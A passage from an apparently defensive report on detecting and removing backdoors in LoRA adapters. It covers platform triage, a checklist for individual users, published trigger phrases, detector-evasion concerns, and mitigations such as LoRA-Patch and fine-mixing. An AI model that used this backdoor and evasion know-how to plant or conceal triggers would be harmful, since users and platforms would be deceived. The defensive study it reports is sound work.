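Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say large sites need triage, which fits the numbers above. A platform can use a flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 to decide which adapters to examine first, but not to justify a public accusation. The platform's options differ mainly in who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Response | If the adapter is harmless | If it is backdoored |
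|---|---|---|
| Review it without a public notice | The platform pays about $25 | People can download it until the review ends |
| Hold a new upload for a second check | The maker waits a few minutes | Nobody downloads it before the result |
| Show a warning | The maker loses some users, and others learn to ignore warnings | People can still download it |
| Block it until a review | The maker loses every new user | The site stops spreading it, but copies elsewhere remain |

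When a platform relies on warnings alone, false alarms can hide real problems, as code scanning on Hugging Face shows. JFrog found a model there, MustEr/vgg16_light, whose embedded code ran an operating-system command when someone used the model. The command only opened the Windows calculator, but an attacker could have used any other command. Scanners had marked the model "suspicious", but more than 28,000 other models had the same label, many of them legitimate, so users could not tell from the label that this one had a real problem.

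According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the company automatically re-examines each flagged model to separate real threats from false alarms. This second stage extracts the code and analyses what it would do, which provides evidence that the first stage doesn't use. For a learned backdoor, the closest equivalent is a trigger that demonstrably works. Finding a trigger confirms the backdoor, but failing to find one doesn't clear the adapter, and many flags would remain unresolved.

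JFrog also sells a proxy that blocks downloads of models it considers high-risk, so the hosting site can show a warning while a bank or hospital can choose to block the download. The same approach would work for backdoor scores, because a company that uses a dozen adapters can tolerate a false positive rate that would be unworkable for a site with 100,000.

A platform that generates pictures on its own servers can also let people use a flagged adapter while it checks their prompts. Liu and Zhang's prompt-by-prompt version takes about a thousandth of a second per prompt and caught an average of 96% of prompts containing a trigger across 15 attack settings. It also flagged 3.65% of ordinary prompts, so someone who made 100 pictures would get about three or four false alarms.

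### Letting the uploader appeal

With 1,000 clean adapters flagged for every ten backdoored ones, most appeals would come from people who had done nothing wrong. An uploader can't easily prove that an adapter has no backdoor, but can supply the training data and settings.

The platform could then retrain the adapter for around 67 cents, on the earlier assumption. If the data contained poisoned examples, a reviewer would have a good chance of spotting them. An attacker would more likely hand over clean data instead of the data the adapter was really trained on. In that case, the platform could publish its own retrained version, which wouldn't have the backdoor. This wouldn't work for makers who can't share their data, such as a company that trained on customer emails.

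Reviewers handling appeals would also have to deal with hidden triggers that aren't attacks. Some makers plant a trigger as a fingerprint so they can later prove a model is theirs. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss such triggers. Others publish backdoored models for research. A maker could tell the platform about the trigger in confidence, and a reviewer could test whether it does only what the maker describes. The platform could leave a labelled research adapter online with a clear warning.

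### What a "passed" label would imply

In the running example, a detector with 95% recall misses one backdoored adapter in 20. Among the adapters it passes, about one in 198,000 has a backdoor, compared with one in 10,000 before the scan. At 50% recall the figure is one in 20,000, and at 10% it is one in 11,000, hardly better than no scan. Even a detector that passed every adapter would be right 99.99% of the time, so a site can't show that its label works by citing how few passed adapters turn out to have backdoors.

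Laboratory recall figures probably overstate the share of real attacks a detector would catch. Detectors do worse on attacks missing from their reference sets, and uploaders can test an adapter against a public detector and adjust it before publishing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't do this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about Microsoft's scanner, since a backdoor trained against a known test may not show the signs the scanner looks for.

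A "passed" label for backdoors would also lead many users to stop checking adapters themselves. Hugging Face's documentation, as Protect AI quotes it, makes users responsible for checking whether something is safe, and the label would undercut that message. It would do less harm if it included its limits, the date and the detector's version, and applied to one file, identified by its hash. It could read, "Weight check, version 3, 5 December 2026. No match for six known attack types on this base model. Other triggers not tested."

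## What can one person check before using a downloaded adapter?

One person can rule out most ordinary malware in a few minutes and catch a crude backdoor in an evening, but can't show that an adapter has no backdoor.

Suppose the user has a home graphics card with 16 GB of memory and wants an adapter that labels a small company's emails PHISHING or NORMAL. The adapter is a rank-16 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. If it had a backdoor, it would label phishing emails NORMAL whenever they contained the trigger. The checks below start with those that give the most protection for the least effort, and the times are rough estimates.

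| Step | Time | Skill and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Files and bundled code | 5 minutes | A web browser |
| Publisher and base model | 10 minutes | A web browser |
| Configuration file | 5 minutes | A text editor |
| Weight statistics | Seconds to compute, hours to calibrate | Python, and a graphics card to train clean adapters |
| Comparison of outputs | An evening | Basic Python and a graphics card |

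### Files and bundled code

The user should download as little as possible, usually just adapter_config.json and the weights file, preferably in safetensors format. The chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can come from Meta's release of the base model. This avoids any scripts or altered templates in the adapter's repository. An adapter that adds new tokens needs its own tokenizer files, which the user also has to inspect.

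The organisation LayerFault publishes deliberately unsafe repositories for testing security scanners. Its examples show what else a download can contain, including hidden instructions, tokenizers with reassigned special tokens, and custom loaders. A custom loader is Python code in the repository that the loading software finds through a setting called auto_map. Hugging Face's software runs this code only if the user allows it, usually by switching on an option called trust_remote_code. An ordinary LoRA for Llama doesn't need that permission, so a publisher's request for it is a good reason to stop.

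The user should also keep the file and its SHA-256 hash, because the publisher could later replace it with another version. If the user finds nothing at this step, it is reasonable to open the file, but a learned backdoor is as likely as before.

### The publisher and the base model

A new account, or one whose name imitates that of a well-known company, is a reason to look for another adapter. An established account with many users is a better sign, but an honest maker can still train on data somebody else poisoned. Published training data helps most, because the user can search it for phrases that recur in examples with the wrong label.

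The user should load the base model directly from Meta's page instead of letting the software fetch whatever the configuration file names. An unfamiliar name there isn't necessarily suspicious. Lelle, for example, used a copy of Qwen redistributed by Unsloth, which makes training software. A user who already has a copy of the base model can compare its hash with the developer's release. The user should then test whether the adapter does its advertised job on ten or so emails. If it doesn't, it was probably made for another base model, and further checks with this one would be meaningless.

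Some publishers offer only a merged model. *Origin Tracer* (2025) presents a method for testing whether such a model comes from its stated base and for recovering the LoRA's rank, even if someone has rearranged or rescaled the weights to disguise them. When a separate adapter file is also available, it is the better choice because it is much easier to examine.

Passing this step means the user has the right base model and no obvious reason to distrust the publisher, but it doesn't show how the adapter behaves.

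### The configuration file

A user can estimate the size of the weights file from the rank and the list of changed matrices in the configuration file. At rank 16, an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B holds about 6.8 million numbers, or 14 MB at 16 bits each. One that also changes the key, output and three feed-forward matrices holds about 42 million, or 84 MB. Files stored at 32 bits are twice as large.

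An adapter file much bigger than its low-rank updates need contains something else, often whole layers listed under "modules_to_save" in the configuration. The output layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone has 525 million numbers, which take up more than 1 GB. Honest makers sometimes store whole layers, for instance when they add new tokens. But the weight checks described earlier cover only the low-rank updates, so they would miss a backdoor in a layer stored whole.

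LayerFault's *lora-anomaly-suite* is a tiny adapter with an odd rank, odd scaling, whole saved layers and unusual norms, all of which a scanner should detect. These features are unusual, but they don't show that an adapter has a backdoor. Lelle's clean and backdoored filters had the same configuration, so an ordinary configuration file can only help the user work out which other checks might apply.

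### Weight statistics

None of the published thresholds fits a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Check | Closest published calibration | Problem for this adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Llama 3.2 1B | The best statistic and its threshold changed with the base model |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | The method needs new calibration for each base model |
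| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | The value updates have a different shape |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues released their early detector with its 500 adapters, so a user can reproduce the result on the 3B model but can't apply the detector to an 8B one. Sun and colleagues trained their main classifiers on value updates of 4,096 by 4,096, but those in Llama 3.1 8B are 1,024 by 4,096. Their PADBench collection includes adapters for a Llama 3 model. A skilled user could train a classifier on those adapters, but it might work badly on other attacks and ranks.

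A user could instead train a few clean adapters and compute Lelle's single number, but this method barely worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the model closest in size among those Lelle tested. Most people should therefore skip this step and record the weights as "not checked".

A quick look at the numbers can still reveal a damaged file or a matrix far larger than the others, but it won't reveal a backdoor like Lelle's, which raised the norms only slightly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) may eventually offer individuals a better check. Its method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and doesn't need a labelled set of clean and backdoored adapters.

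### Outputs with and without the adapter

The user should spend most of the evening on this step. With randomness turned off, the user first runs about 60 phishing emails from a public collection and some ordinary mail through the base model alone, then with the adapter. Next, the user puts a possible trigger phrase in front of each phishing email and counts how many the adapter now labels NORMAL. If the phrase changes the adapter's answers but not the base model's, the cause is probably something the adapter learned. If it changes both, the phrase may just be confusing.

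Phrases worth trying include:

- wording that could plausibly appear in the emails, such as "scanned by" and the name of a security product
- triggers from published research, such as "cf" and "SolidGoldMagikarp"
- past and future years, since many programs put the date into the prompt automatically
- technical citations, claims of authority and strings of rare words

The list should also include three triggers used in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026): "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". One of the paper's attacks requires all three together, so the user should also try some combinations.

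Capitalization also affects whether a phrase activates a backdoor. In Lelle's Llama 3.2 1B adapters with a strong backdoor, phrases that began with a lowercase "per" activated it 89% to 96% of the time, while the original trigger in capitals did so only 5% to 8% of the time. Users should therefore test each phrase in both lower case and capitals.

Testing many phrases on a few emails is better than testing a few phrases on many. If a trigger works 90% of the time, it will get at least two of five phishing emails past the filter in more than 99.9% of tests. A trigger that works half the time will do so in 81%. The user can pick five phishing emails that the adapter normally labels correctly, try 500 phrases on them, and then rerun on all 60 emails only the phrases that let two or more through. The first round takes 2,500 prompts, or about eight minutes at 0.2 seconds each, which is ten times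 slower than the rented GPU assumed earlier.

Lelle also tried an automatic search that needs no list. It scores 64 random six-token phrases by how strongly they push the filter from INJECTION towards BENIGN, then improves the best ones by changing one token at a time. In a very small test, the search perfectly separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones. The method suits someone who has no guesses left to try.

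A person who knows that a model has a backdoor may still be unable to find it. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a contestant's attempt to find the triggers that the trading firm Jane Street had planted in three models. Trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity didn't work, and the contestant cracked some of the models only with other methods that required access to their internals. The models had 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer.

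If nothing turns up, the user can conclude that the adapter works on these emails and that the tested phrases don't trigger a strong backdoor, but an untested phrase still could.

### Programs a hobbyist can run now

The user can run picklescan or Fickling on pickle files and gguf-radar on GGUF files, but these programs don't look for learned backdoors.

AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), which Google released in April 2026, is the easiest program to install for examining a model's behaviour. The *AMS* page on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, lists version 0.1.3 and states that the program isn't an officially supported Google product. AMS can load models at 8 or 4 bits per number, so an 8B model fits on the user's graphics card. It also runs without one, but much more slowly.

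AMS feeds the model pairs of similar prompts, such as a request to build an explosive device and one to build a birdhouse, and measures how much the model's internal activity differs between them. A small difference suggests that someone has removed the model's safety training. A threat diagram in Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) includes hidden-trigger backdoors, but the published tests don't cover them.

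*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested AMS on 14 ordinary, untuned and "uncensored" models. AMS classified 10 of them correctly when Messenger set the thresholds without using the model under test. One uncensored model complied with 97% of harmful requests but scored 5.45, far above the passing score of 3.5. An adapter with a backdoor that acts only on a trigger could also pass.

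AMS is more useful for comparing an adapted model with its base. Its documented commands take a complete model, so the user would first merge the adapter into a spare copy of the base. AMS then measures how much the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts have turned. In a similar comparison by Huo and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter turned the model's "refusal direction" moderately, while five adapters with backdoors that unlock harmful answers turned it much further. A large turn is a good reason to discard an adapter, though this test included only one clean adapter. A small turn would be little evidence that the phishing filter is safe, because its backdoor would have nothing to do with refusing requests.

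Lelle, Sun's group and Huo's group also publish code, but they wrote it for their own experiments. A user should check when it was last updated and expect to adapt it to a new base model. LayerFault's public page offers 399 test models but no scanner.

### Image adapters

The checks on files and publishers are the same for image adapters. Many of these adapters have no separate configuration file, so the user has to read the settings from the header of the weights file. If the header has no training notes, the user can still get the rank from the matrix shapes.

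The user can compare pictures generated with and without the adapter, using the same prompts and random seed so that chance differences don't obscure the adapter's effect. The prompts should include the advertised trigger word, ordinary words and brand names. The user looks for anything the prompt didn't request, such as a logo, a web address or a particular face.

Liu and Zhang's scan can shorten the list of words by ranking how suspicious they are. The ranking doesn't need the 200 reference adapters that the scan's threshold requires. Using the scan takes some programming, but generating four pictures for each of the top five words then takes only a few minutes.

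Some of the language-model tools don't carry over to image generators. AMS and LoRA-Patch both rely on how a chat model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on two models that process images, with at least 99% accuracy, but one classifies photographs and the other answers questions about them, and neither generates pictures.

The user should test adapters in the same combinations they plan to use, since two adapters that each look harmless can form a backdoor together. A clean result covers only the pictures the user looked at. Inspecting every picture before publishing it gives some continuing protection, which an automatic service lacks.

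### Limiting the damage

If the checks leave doubt, the user can restrict what the model can do. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) warns of a 35 MB adapter that turns a trusted model into a tool for secretly leaking data. A model without internet access can't send data out by itself, and one that can't access passwords or customer records has less to leak. If a model has tools for sending email or running commands, a person should approve each use.

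These limits don't help much with the phishing filter, because it already outputs only one of two labels and a backdoor does its harm by making it choose the wrong one. The user should keep the email provider's own filter running and treat the adapter as a second opinion, so that an email containing the trigger has to get past both.

### Trying to remove a backdoor

LoRA-Patch, from Huo's group, tries to suppress a backdoor while the model runs, without changing the adapter or the base model. It targets backdoors that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and it works as follows:

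1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model. At each of the last eight layers, subtract the average internal activity for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction b.
2. Do the same with the adapter loaded to get its direction, c.
3. Remove the part of c that points along b, and scale what remains to length 1. Call this o.
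4. Whenever the adapted model runs, add 1.1b + 0.6o to its activity at each of those layers.

For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). This pushes the model back towards refusing.

Huo and colleagues tested the patch on adapters trained to solve school maths problems, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table shows average results across five attacks, and the last column shows the patch's effect on adapters without backdoors.

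| Base model | Attack success, before and after | Maths accuracy, before and after | Clean adapter's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8%, 39.0% | 72.3%, 70.3% | 72.3%, 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7%, 40.2% | 70.6%, 69.2% | 70.0%, 70.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2%, 50.1% | 59.7%, 57.4% | 61.7%, 60.0% |

The patch did little harm to clean adapters' maths performance, but this test doesn't measure whether it makes them refuse more harmless requests.

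After patching, attacks still succeed too often for a suspect adapter to be safe. If each request has an independent 40% chance of working, an attacker who tries three has a 78% chance that at least one will. The patch did worse on a general-knowledge task, where it reduced attack success on Llama 3.1 8B only from 75% to 60%. When the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's, the patch reduced attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 79% to 62%.

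The choice of harmless prompts made a large difference. On Llama 3 8B, attack success after patching averaged 39% when the harmless prompts were maths problems and 23% when they were general instructions. Accuracy was about the same in both cases. A user who tries the patch should probably start with general instructions.

Building the patch took 15 seconds but needed 22.9 GB of graphics memory, more than this user's card has. Huo and colleagues tested the patch only on rank-32 adapters and on backdoors that unlock harmful answers, so there is no reason to expect it to help with a phishing filter that has learned to give the wrong label.

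Fine-mixing is closer to what that filter needs. It blends the suspect weights with the clean base model's weights, then trains the result on clean data. Giving the suspect weights a share m in the blend produces

(1 − m)W₀ + m(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + mΔW,

so the blend turns down the adapter's strength, and the extra training restores its skill at the task. Sun and colleagues compared it with two other methods on a backdoored adapter that sorts movie reviews.

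| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| More training on clean data | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Sun's group gives 4.60% as the rate without an attack, so fine-mixing removed most of the backdoor's effect with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test covered only one task, with a fixed wrong answer. More training on clean data worked fairly well on this task but didn't reduce attack success in Huo's tests, where the average on Llama 3 8B went from 76.8% to 78.4%. This is probably because clean movie reviews directly correct the wrong labels, while maths problems don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

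### Training a replacement

Fine-mixing requires clean, labelled examples of the task. A user who has those can instead train a new adapter on them and avoid the suspect weights. A few hundred examples and 200 training steps were enough for Lelle's filter, and QLoRA makes training on an 8B model practical on a home graphics card. For a simple job like sorting email, this is usually a better use of time than trying to establish that a stranger's adapter is safe.

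The user still has to read the training data, because a public dataset can be poisoned too. Sorting the examples by label and counting the phrases that recur under each label would expose a trigger as crude as Lelle's.

Training a new adapter doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in the base model. Zhao, Gan and colleagues found in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that triggers planted in a model still worked after adapter training, and worked better than after retraining the full model. The user should therefore train the replacement adapter on Meta's original release of Llama.
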